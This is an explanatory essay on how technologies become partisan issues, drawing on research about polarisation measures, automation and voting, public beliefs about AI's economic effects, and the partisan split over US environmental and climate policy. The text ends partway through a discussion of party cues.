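# Why new technologies divide politics, and whether AI policy can avoid tribal conflict

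## What does it mean for a technology to become a party issue?

A technology becomes a party issue when supporters of rival parties take opposite sides on it and people's views on it start to signal which party they support. This happens to only some disputed technologies. Others remain a matter for regulators, companies and experts, or divide people by religion, region or trade while each party is split. Historians and social scientists have looked for explanations in the economic losses a technology causes, the choices of politicians and interest groups, and the psychology of group identity. Governments are now writing rules for AI, which makes it more urgent to understand what turns a technology into a party issue and whether anyone can prevent that from happening to AI.

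### Four meanings of "polarised"

Both questions need a more exact vocabulary than everyday political talk provides, because the word "polarised" covers at least four different developments.

Issue polarisation happens when opinions on a policy question move towards opposite extremes. Suppose most people want moderate rules for a technology, and ten years later half of them want a ban and half want no rules at all. Opinion has polarised, whichever parties those people vote for. In *Once More Unto the Breach*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) gives two American cases in which deep division did not set one party against the other. From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, the Democratic Party contained both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of further civil rights laws, with Republicans in between. In the late 1960s, the Democratic Party also included both protesters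 against the Vietnam War and the police and blue-collar workers who attacked them.

Sorting occurs when existing opinions come to line up with party. It can happen without anyone's views becoming more extreme, and it is the most common reason a technology looks like a party issue in opinion polls.

Party-line voting involves only lawmakers. It happens when most members of one party vote against most members of the other, and it can happen on questions the public has barely noticed.

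Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, regardless of how much people disagree on policy. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* that people can feel it without holding extreme opinions. In some settings, it can grow while policy differences shrink. Mason (2015) observed that bias and anger among American partisans had increased more than their positions on issues had moved. Politics is usually called tribal when people choose their positions and judge their opponents mainly by group membership.

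### Two hundred voters

Parties can move far apart on an issue while overall public support stays the same. For example, a proposed rule that companies must test a new technology before selling it might at first have the support of 50 out of 100 Democrats and 50 out of 100 Republicans. Some years later, 80 of the Democrats and 20 of the Republicans might support it, which is still 100 people out of 200.

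| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Total in favour | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0 points |
| After | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 60 points |

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of the two parties' supporters who hold a view. Here the gap has grown from 0 to 60 points, though the same number of people favor the rule as before.

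It may be that nobody in the example changed their mind about the rule. Thirty Democrats who opposed it could have become Republicans, and thirty Republicans who supported it could have become Democrats. Or everyone could have kept their party while thirty people on each side adopted their party's view. The table would look the same either way, so researchers would have to survey the same people more than once to tell which had happened. Fiorina cites research which found that abortion was the only issue of the modern period that led Americans to change party to match their opinion. On other issues, they changed their opinion to match their party.

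Abortion is also a real example of the pattern in the table. According to Fiorina, the average Republican and the average Democrat differed little on it until the early 1990s, and the parties have moved steadily apart since then. Yet national opinion hardly changed for more than four decades. When surveys listed six circumstances in which a woman might seek an abortion, the average American thought it should be legal in about four of them. Support for legal abortion did rise between 2016 and 2022 in cases that didn't involve danger to the woman's health, rape or a serious defect in the fetus.

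Some political scientists think the distinction between sorting and polarisation is exaggerated. In *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), Alan Abramowitz called them two sides of the same phenomenon and argued that the trend had reached most of the public, not just a minority of activists. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (2025), Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman find that some Republicans and Democrats have polarised across whole policy programmes, and that the two parties have done so differently.

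Part of this quarrel is about how answers are combined. Suppose a researcher scores answers to four policy questions as +1 for liberal and −1 for conservative, then adds them up. A voter with two answers of each kind scores 0 and looks like a centrist. If that voter later gives four liberal answers, the score rises to 4, the far end of the scale, although no answer is more extreme than the earlier liberal ones. Fiorina interprets the apparent polarisation in such combined scores as voters becoming more consistent in this way. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) similarly summarises survey research as showing that opinions have clustered together more than they have diverged. Researchers studying a single technology should therefore look at the answers on that technology, and at both the total and the gap.

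Sorting can change how lawmakers vote on the testing rule, even though the rule still has its 100 supporters, because American lawmakers must first win a primary, the election in which a party's voters choose its candidate. Before sorting, a Republican lawmaker displeased half of the party's voters whether he or she backed the rule or opposed it. Afterwards, backing it displeases 80 in every 100. Nearly all Republican lawmakers now have a reason to vote no, including those who privately like the rule, and nearly all Democratic lawmakers have a reason to vote yes.

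That matters because an ordinary bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. One party seldom controls all three, and the rule's sponsors can no longer look for missing votes in the other party. Party leaders may also prefer conflict to passing a law. As Fiorina argues in *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, each party is a minority of the public and fights for a majority at every election, so it has an incentive to make the other look bad.

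Votes in Congress fit this account. In 1981, 48 House Democrats helped pass President Reagan's tax cuts. No Republican in either chamber voted for the Affordable Care Act of 2010 or the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and both became law only because Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency. Voters have sorted less completely than the politicians they elect. By Fiorina's figures, about a quarter of Republicans think abortion should always be a woman's choice, and a similar share of Democrats oppose stricter gun laws.

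### How researchers measure each kind

Researchers measure issue polarisation by asking people to place themselves on a scale, often with seven points, and checking whether answers cluster at the two ends. Americans' answers to five long-running questions, including ones on health insurance and military spending, were somewhat more extreme in 2020 than in 1984, but most people still stood nearer the middle. Researchers measure sorting by the partisan gap, which is the difference between the answers of each party's supporters.

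The main weakness of survey answers is that people have no stake in them, so some people answer to show loyalty to their party. In *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024), Fiorina describes polls in which half of Republicans said that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and a majority of Democrats said that inflation rose under Reagan. When researchers paid people for correct answers, nearly half of such partisan errors disappeared. Researchers cannot run the same check on a question such as "Should the government regulate this technology?", which has no correct answer, so it is hard to know how much of a partisan gap on a new technology comes from people showing loyalty. The gap also does not measure how strongly people feel, since a mild preference counts as much as a fixed conviction.

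Lawmakers leave a firmer record in roll-call votes, where each member's choice is public. Since 1953, Congressional Quarterly has counted "party unity" votes, in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. Between 1972 and 2022, their share of roll calls rose from 27.1 to 53.1 per cent in the House and from 36.5 to 83.1 per cent in the Senate, according to Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024). Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) put the share for Congress as a whole at 85.3 per cent in 2025, more than ten points above the previous record.

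But this measure depends on what comes to a vote. Senate Republicans won 577 party unity votes in 2025, 338 of them on nominations. Roll Call counts the vote to end debate on a nominee separately from the vote to confirm them, and acknowledges that procedural votes inflate the total. The measure therefore reflects fights over appointments as well as disagreement about laws.

Comparisons over long periods have a deeper version of the same problem. Political scientists often place lawmakers on a left-to-right scale based on who votes with whom. *A House Divided?* (Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski, 2016) tested the best-known scale of this type on civil rights. Taken literally, the scores imply that today's Democrats would have opposed federal protection for black voters in 1877 and a bill against lynching in 1922. The scale had tracked the Democratic Party's voting coalition while the party's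 position on race reversed. In 2006 the Senate renewed the Voting Rights Act by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 390 to 33, after fights over narrower amendments. Parties can therefore split on frequent votes while broadly agreeing on what an earlier generation fought about.

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They subtract a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own, so someone who rates their own party 70 and the other party 30 scores 40. Iyengar and colleagues report that the average difference in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to 41 in 2016. Most of the increase came from people rating the other party more coldly. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined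 even further* (2025) gives the average rating of the opposite party, among people who spoke to an interviewer, as 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024.

It is less clear whom people have in mind when they answer. The survey asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and about the two parties after that, and people who hear a party's name tend to think of its leaders and activists. A low score may express a view of the president without any ill will towards a neighbour, or it may reflect disagreement on policy, which the measure is supposed to leave out. Thermometer scores are therefore better evidence of a trend than of hatred. The scores also depend on the method of interview, as people who fill in the questionnaire alone rate the other party about 6 to 8 points lower. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026) concludes that such seemingly innocuous choices can yield substantially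 different results.

### Cues, ownership and subsystems

Most people have no settled view of a technology when it first appears in politics, and many look to their party for one. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use to form their own view. For example, a voter who has never read a bill on data centres might decide to oppose it because she hears that her party's governor does. An LSE blog post (2019) describes an experiment in which people would support either a generous or a restrictive welfare policy as long as it came from their own party.

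Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. If voters trust Democrats more on health care, Democrats own that issue, and they gain when a campaign focuses on hospitals, even among people who dislike a particular Democratic bill. A new technology has no obvious owner. The party that benefits from raising it may depend on whether voters come to see it as a matter of jobs, national security or child protection.

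Many technical questions never reach voters, because a policy subsystem deals with them. A policy subsystem is the set of committees, agencies, interest groups and experts who regularly handle one policy area. For American pesticide rules, these include the agriculture committees of Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency, farmers' organisations, chemical manufacturers and toxicologists. They may disagree fiercely, but they bargain over residue limits and labels, and few voters know which party wants what. An issue can leave its subsystem when party leaders take it up in public, and voters then begin to receive cues about where each party stands.

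### Why American findings may not travel

Most research on these processes comes from the United States, whose political system is unusual. Two parties win almost every seat, so party conflict over a new issue is almost always between those two. Voters elect the president separately from Congress, and Congress has two equally powerful chambers, so a determined minority has several chances to block a bill. Primaries also put politicians under pressure from their own party's voters.

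In most other developed democracies, the party or coalition with a parliamentary majority chooses the head of government, as Fiorina notes in *Historical Context* (2024). Many of these countries have several sizeable parties, and party organisations often have more say over candidates. A small party can then make a technology its cause while the larger ones stay divided or indifferent, and parties that clash over it may still have to govern together. Other countries have not simply followed the American trend. In the Hoover Institution's *Essays on Contemporary American Politics*, Fiorina writes that the major European parties have moved closer together, become less sorted, or both, while their electorates have changed little.

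Measurements also need adapting for multiparty countries. In the United States, researchers can subtract one party's rating from the other's. In a multiparty country, they may have to ask for ratings of seven, 13 or more parties, as *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization* (2025) notes, and must then decide which parties count as the other side.

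## Do people vote differently when a technology threatens their work?

One explanation for why a technology enters party politics is that it affects people's incomes unevenly. A new machine raises total income by letting an economy produce more, but the losses fall on particular trades and the towns where those trades cluster. The people who lose organise against the technology or vote for whoever promises to protect them. A party that wants their votes takes up their cause, and people who have gained from the technology then have a reason to support that party's opponents.

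This chain of events can break at several points. Workers who lose out may find other work that pays as well. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) point out in *Political machinery* that automation eliminated the jobs of American telephone operators, railroad telegraphers and longshoremen during the twentieth century, but most workers could move into better-paid jobs because manufacturing kept growing and people were staying longer in education. Workers who do end up worse off may blame imports or immigrants rather than machines, or they may stop voting. There may be too few of them for a party to seek their votes. Or both parties may promise to protect them, leaving no partisan gap.

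### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machinery between 1811 and 1813 because they feared losing their jobs. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, a larger army than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808, according to Frey and colleagues. The machines spread anyway. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain grew by about 46 per cent and real wages by only 14 per cent, although historians still argue about the wage figures. Handloom weavers' earnings fell to bare subsistence, and in Northamptonshire, former weavers crowded into farm work at lower pay.

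Farm labourers soon faced new machines too. Threshing grain by hand to separate it from its husks had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

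The riots followed a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium, so machines were not the only possible cause. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the machines mattered. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys of the time, and compared the results with riot records for 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

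That comparison could be misleading. Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected whether farmers bought machines but had no other obvious connection with rioting. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, soil type had made no clear difference to unrest. These results are good evidence that the machines themselves helped cause the riots.

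The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives about 6.5 extra riots for each extra machine, while the simpler comparison gives about 0.4. The larger number shouldn't be taken literally, because the newspapers missed most machines and each one in the data probably stands for several others. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements.

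Labourers rioted less over machines where they had other ways to support themselves. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, since they could not use the soil method on these smaller groups of parishes.

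It is unclear whether the violence achieved anything. An early version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where workers had rioted, but the published article does not repeat the claim. Few of these workers could vote, so most could not reward a party for taking their side.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

Workers now have the vote, and economists have looked for the effects of industrial robots in election results. Frey and colleagues asked whether American counties with more robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. They had no count of robots for each area, so they estimated an area's exposure from its industries:

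*exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (share of the area's workers in the industry × national increase in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)*

Suppose 20 per cent of an area's workers make cars and the rest work in shops. If carmakers across the country add 10 robots per 1,000 workers and shops add none, the area's exposure is 0.2 × 10, or 2. An area with 5 per cent of its workers in car factories has an exposure of 0.5. Two areas with the same mix of industries have the same exposure, even if one has no robots.

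Frey and colleagues calculated exposure to robots for 722 local labour markets, using the growth in robots from 2011 to 2015. They then compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. That share rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county with high exposure (above three-quarters of counties) than in one with low exposure (above only a quarter). The gap shrank to about 0.4 points once they allowed for education, race, manufacturing jobs, Chinese imports and other differences, and compared only counties in the same state.

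Their preferred estimate implies a gap of about 0.9 points between the same two counties. It uses each area's mix of industries in 1980, so that recent local troubles don't distort it. From this they calculated that if robot use had barely grown in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency.

That conclusion is far less secure than the finding that exposed counties swung towards Trump. In the calculation, Clinton needs Pennsylvania to win and carries it by 0.01 per cent of the vote. The true effect of robots could plausibly be 50 per cent smaller or larger than the estimate, and if it were even slightly smaller, Trump would still have won Pennsylvania and the presidency.

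A more general weakness of the method is that an area's industries are linked to much besides its use of robots. A district full of car factories may also have fewer graduates, declining unions, or plants that are closing because of foreign competition, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Frey and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using robot adoption in ten European countries in place of American adoption, since local conditions in Michigan could hardly have influenced it. With all the other factors included, the result was too imprecise to be useful. And because the data describe counties, they can't show whether the voters who switched to Trump were the people whose jobs were at risk or their neighbours.

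### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Surveys of individual voters avoid that last problem. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) used them to study support for radical-right parties, which are nationalist and usually oppose immigration, in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

To measure a person's exposure to robots, the researchers estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. They scored those jobs by how easily machines could do them, and multiplied the result by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country. They didn't use current jobs because a car worker who lost that job to a robot and became a cleaner would then count as safe, and this was exactly the kind of voter they wanted to find.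 Their measure also captures people who never got the factory job they might have had twenty years earlier.

Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports a difference of 3.5 percentage points in support for the radical right between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure, the same levels compared above. That is large relative to average support for these parties in the sample, which was only about 5 per cent.

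*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, shows that exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to find their household income insufficient. They were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. One would expect these intermediate steps if economic losses were changing votes.

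The main reason for caution is that the exposure score is partly based on education, which also affects people's views on immigration and tradition. The score may therefore partly reflect a cultural difference between graduates and everyone else. When Anelli and colleagues allowed for occupational class, personal values and attitudes to gay rights, the estimated effect on radical-right voting fell by about a quarter but remained clear.

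The timing of robot purchases could also distort the results. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and if voters are then happier with mainstream parties, a simple comparison will understate the effect of robots on voting. Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries. This works only if nothing else affected the same industries across Europe at the same time. Chinese competition could have done so, but the researchers report that the result holds when they account for globalisation.

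There is also some doubt about whether robots harm these workers. Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) list several studies that found losses among production workers or people with less education, but they also cite research that found employment gains in France, even for unskilled production workers, and no harm to low-skilled workers in Finland. The French and Finnish studies measured investment in equipment more broadly, so they don't directly contradict the studies of robots. Still, the economic explanation should be weaker where the losses are small.

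### Workers who gained

Robots are only a small part of the technology that people use at work. More than 90 per cent of the robots operating in Britain in 2017 were in manufacturing, while almost every industry uses computers and software. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed 61,071 British people between 1997 and 2017 to see whether their pay and politics changed as their industries invested more in computers, software and communications equipment. They compared each person with the same person in other years, so fixed traits such as family background can't explain the results.

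Every extra £1,000 of this equipment per worker raised graduates' pay by about 40p an hour and cut the pay of people with no qualifications by 16p. Gallego and colleagues estimate that about 61 per cent of workers gained in pay, although some of them also faced a slightly higher risk of unemployment. About 20 per cent were clear losers.

The winners became more satisfied with the political status quo. The same £1,000 made graduates about 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the Conservatives, and more likely to vote by about the same amount. They also became more likely to support whichever party was in government. Less educated workers moved away from the Conservatives, and there was some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards the radical-right UK Independence Party.

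These effects are small, and the method may miss some of the worst losses because it compares people only while they stay in the same industry. Anyone pushed out by technology drops out of the comparison. Even so, the results fill a gap left by the research on robots by showing that a technology can create more contented voters than angry ones. In Britain, the contented voters also became more likely to turn out.

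Digital technology changed how people in Britain voted without becoming an issue between the parties. Gallego and colleagues found that it was a marginal topic in party manifestos. Labour paid it particularly little attention, although its voters might have been expected to include many of the people it hurt. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. People whose work is threatened by a technology can change their vote without hearing any politician argue about it.

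### Who do people think AI will hurt?

AI may hurt different workers than earlier technologies did. Industrial robots mainly do manual work, while AI can do the work of office staff, writers and managers. Some of the British graduates who gained from computers could therefore lose from AI, and educated people are more likely to vote. This is only a possibility, because most political research on AI so far has studied what people expect from it rather than how they have voted.

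*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez et al., 2026), published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expect to win and lose from AI. The questions covered prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). The researchers used latent class analysis to group people who gave similar patterns of answers, whatever their age or income, and found four types of belief. The most optimistic people expect AI to assist workers and lower prices, but a significant part of the public expects it to harm consumers and replace workers' skills.

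People who saw AI as a threat tended to prefer policies that delay job losses, perhaps by limiting automation, over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines, and concluded that politicians could easily use them.

The economic explanation holds only if those beliefs come from people's own prospects, or at least from concern about other workers. A single survey can't establish that, because people may have got their view of AI from the party they already supported. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) announced a two-year project to track Americans' beliefs about AI at work. If the project interviews the same people repeatedly, it could help show whether the belief or the party loyalty came first.

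*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The two groups had systematically different ideas of how AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. A politician who doesn't expect the losses that voters fear is less likely to campaign on them, at least until a rival does.

Worried people also do not always organise. Stanford Department of History's *The missing politics of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* contrasts the many reform movements that Americans formed in response to industrialisation with what it calls a "strange passivity" towards digital technology and AI. The comparison is loose, because those earlier movements took decades to develop.

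### Why losses don't decide which party gains

The studies of robots found that exposure to them brought gains for Trump's Republicans and Europe's radical right. Left-wing parties gained nothing, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. But losing a job to a machine does not in itself make a person right-wing, and the losers might be expected to turn left. Anelli and colleagues cite research showing that workers in jobs at risk of automation want the government to do more to reduce inequality.

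Anelli and colleagues suggest that this had much to do with the parties voters could choose from. Mainstream parties of the left and right had adopted similar welfare policies, and governments short of money could not credibly promise to compensate workers who lost out. Trade unions, which had long connected factory workers to left-wing parties, were weaker. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig told PsyPost that union decline was probably part of the reason and that the team was collecting union membership data to test this. If so, the left might have gained support from workers exposed to the same robots in a country with stronger unions.

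Voters may also direct their anger at something other than the technology. In one experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants had to propose which workers to lay off, and they chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Some people do blame technology, though. In a 2014 survey of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54, 35 per cent gave jobs being replaced by technology as a reason, compared with 32 per cent who mentioned jobs going overseas.

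Another possible explanation for the American result is that people who are doing badly vote against whoever is in power. Because a Democrat was president in 2016, that election alone can't separate votes against the government from votes for Trump's economic nationalism. According to the political scientist Yotam Margalit's review of research, which Gallego and colleagues discuss, people who lose jobs or income sometimes turn against the government, sometimes support the left or a radical party, and sometimes don't vote. Margalit found that researchers knew very little about when each happens.

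Voters can swing heavily towards one party without the parties disagreeing about the technology. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 58 per cent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines. If these people are spread evenly across both parties, each party has a reason to promise them something and neither gains much by opposing them. A partisan gap is more likely when the people who lose out already belong mostly to one party, or when party leaders take opposite sides and their voters follow.

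## How did environmental protection become a party issue in the United States?

American party leaders took opposite sides on the environment after most of them had voted together for two decades. This is the best-documented case of a technical subject becoming a party issue, because researchers have counted the votes, polls, hearings and news stories from those years. Researchers still disagree about what caused the split and whether anyone could have prevented it.

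### Agreement from Nixon to the first President Bush

In 1970 Congress passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act. No senator and only one member of the House voted against them. President Nixon, a Republican, signed them into law and created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Between 1969 and 1976 Congress also passed laws on water pollution, endangered species and toxic chemicals, mostly with large majorities from both parties. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) explains that politicians ran little risk by supporting such laws, because public concern was high and few people had yet felt the costs.

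Democratic lawmakers already supported these laws somewhat more than Republicans did. A study of House votes in the 1970s found that the parties differed even after accounting for members' districts. Voters differed a little too. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment, according to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. That gap closed during the 1980s because support rose faster among Republicans. By 1990 more than 70 per cent of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more.

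The gap closed while Ronald Reagan was president, although he had promised to cut regulation. His administration reduced funding for climate research but backed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Reagan called the treaty "a monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it 83 to 0 in March 1988.

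Two years later, Congress extended the Clean Air Act to deal with acid rain and other pollution. The House passed the bill by 401 votes to 25, and 89 senators supported it, including Mitch McConnell, later the Senate Republican leader. Jim Inhofe, then a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, co-sponsored it in the House. In 1992, with President George H. W. Bush's support, the Senate ratified the United Nations climate convention, which left limits on countries' emissions to a later agreement. Senators stood to be counted without having their names recorded, a procedure the Senate normally uses when the result is not in doubt.

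### From the energy tax to Kyoto

Al Gore, a Democrat, had already taken up climate change by then. He had studied under Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to work on global warming, and in the 1980s he led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate hearing that global warming had begun. Several other climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet strong enough to say so, but news coverage grew quickly. Environmental groups that had worked separately on forests, air pollution or energy conservation now had a common cause.

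Their opponents organised too. In 1989 fossil-fuel companies and manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it closed in 2001. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Climate Change Denial Campaign* calls the coalition a "front group" and names Exxon Mobil, Peabody Coal, Ford and General Motors among the companies that financed opposition to climate policy. Few people could have been sure at the start that this money would go overwhelmingly to one party, because fossil-fuel companies had previously favoured Republicans only slightly.

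In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club and other environmental organisations, which had mostly stayed out of contests between the parties, endorsed them. The following year the new administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which produce little carbon dioxide, but not wind or solar power. The administration granted exemptions to several industries to win votes, which encouraged others to ask for their own. It eventually dropped the proposal and accepted a much smaller tax on petrol.

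Backing the energy tax hurt some members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won both chambers and took the House for the first time in 40 years. The tax was only one reason for the Republican victory. The gun lobby campaigned against Democrats over a ban on assault weapons, and Newt Gingrich ran a national campaign for the Republicans instead of leaving candidates to run local ones.

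Republicans now decided which hearings to hold and whom to invite. In 1995 a House subcommittee investigated whether scientists had distorted the evidence on ozone depletion, global warming and dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. John Doolittle, a California Republican who had introduced a bill to repeal the faster phase-out of CFCs, told the subcommittee that there was no established consensus on the ozone problem. The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously seven years earlier.

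The two parties agreed on one more climate vote in July 1997, when the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95 to 0, against the Clinton administration's position. In it, senators told the administration not to expect ratification of any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or make the United States cut emissions without requiring the same of developing countries. That December, Gore flew to Japan to rescue the talks on the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for developing countries. The administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

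The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues compared national surveys from before and after the public debate over Kyoto in late 1997. During the debate, the administration campaigned for a treaty, conservatives campaigned against one, and news coverage grew enormously. Overall opinion hardly moved. Both before and after, most people believed that the world would warm and that the government should limit air pollution. But strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it, which is the same kind of sorting as in the example of the 200 voters.

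The gap between Democrats and Republicans in Gallup's polls on global warming was about 15 points in 1997. Guber reports that by 2015, 89 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans expected to see the effects of global warming in their lifetime, a gap of 52 points. It was still above 50 in 2021. The earlier surveys asked about spending, so the figures do not form a single series, but they all show the gap widening after 1990.

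Congress split further than the public did. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores lawmakers from 0 to 100 on their votes, and by 2013 the average Democrat scored more than 70 points above the average Republican. A few prominent Republicans resisted the trend. Senator John McCain co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a similar system in California. But Senator Mitch McConnell promised in 2014 to rein in the EPA, and a few months later Senator James Inhofe threw a snowball in the Senate chamber to mock warnings about warming.

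### Conservative think tanks and their scientists

Many researchers trace the Republican change of position to a campaign by conservative think tanks, organisations that supply politicians and journalists with policy papers, speakers and expert witnesses. For *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap collected 224 documents on climate change that 14 of these think tanks circulated between 1990 and 1997. In 71 per cent of them, the writers called the scientific evidence weak or wrong. In 62 per cent, they warned that climate policies would do more harm than good, usually to the economy. In 13 per cent, they argued that warming would be beneficial, for instance because people would spend less on heating and shovel less snow.

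The think tanks produced 27 of these documents from 1990 through 1995, 31 in 1996, and 166 in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. They also switched from books and long studies to press releases and opinion articles. McCright and Dunlap gathered the documents from websites in 1998, so they may have missed older papers that weren't online. That could make the growth look steeper than it was, but it can hardly explain a fivefold increase in a single year.

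Most of the campaign's documents appeared after Republicans had won Congress, so the think tanks may have been following Republican politicians as much as leading them.

In a later article, *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), McCright and Dunlap examined whether the campaign reached lawmakers and journalists. They followed five American scientists who publicly doubted that humans were causing dangerous warming, four of whom held positions at conservative think tanks. McCright and Dunlap then went through all 287 testimonies at the 37 main congressional hearings on global warming between 1990 and 1997. In 1992, committees heard 34 testimonies from other natural scientists and two from the sceptics. From 1995 onwards, the two groups appeared about equally often.

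Committees achieved that balance mainly by hearing fewer mainstream scientists. The sceptics testified seven times in the five years before Republicans took control and six times in the next three, a modest increase in the yearly rate. Other natural scientists almost stopped appearing, with only one testimony in 1997. These counts leave out scientists who ran government agencies or spoke for environmental groups. The sceptics' share had already started to rise in 1994, when Democrats still chaired the committees.

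Newspaper coverage changed in a similar way. McCright and Dunlap compared how often seven large papers cited the five sceptics and five leading climate scientists. In 1990, 33 articles cited the leading scientists and 10 cited the sceptics. By 1996 and 1997 the numbers were about equal. Reporters often quote someone from each side of a dispute, which gave a handful of sceptics as much space as leading researchers.

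McCright and Dunlap's evidence does not support their conclusion that the conservative movement was decisive in keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. Every Democrat who voted on the Byrd-Hagel resolution supported it, so a campaign aimed at conservatives can't be the whole reason the treaty had no chance. McCright and Dunlap acknowledge other causes, including industry lobbying, the expected cost of cutting emissions, and weak support from Democrats and environmental groups. They also found that the campaign had not clearly changed public belief in global warming by 1998. Their counts are better evidence that the think tanks gave Republican lawmakers arguments and witnesses than that the think tanks persuaded voters.

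### Whose messages moved Republican voters?

Democrats may have unintentionally done some of the persuading. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of how many Americans doubted climate science, with yearly figures from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly figures from 2001. They then used software to track news coverage of climate change, including statements by politicians from each party, and checked which kinds of coverage rose and fell with public doubt.

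Doubt about climate change, including among Republican voters, was linked to statements by party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula interpret this as a backlash in which Republicans with no firm view heard Gore or another leading Democrat demand action, concluded that this was a Democratic cause, and became more sceptical.

Public doubt and news coverage can move together for other reasons, such as a recession or a fight over a particular bill. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment testing the effect of party cues on 3,000 Americans. This gave better evidence that the messages themselves changed opinions, although the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks whose users are not typical of the country. Their most detailed polling data also start in 2001, when the parties had already split, so the study is more useful for understanding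 how the gap grew than how it began.

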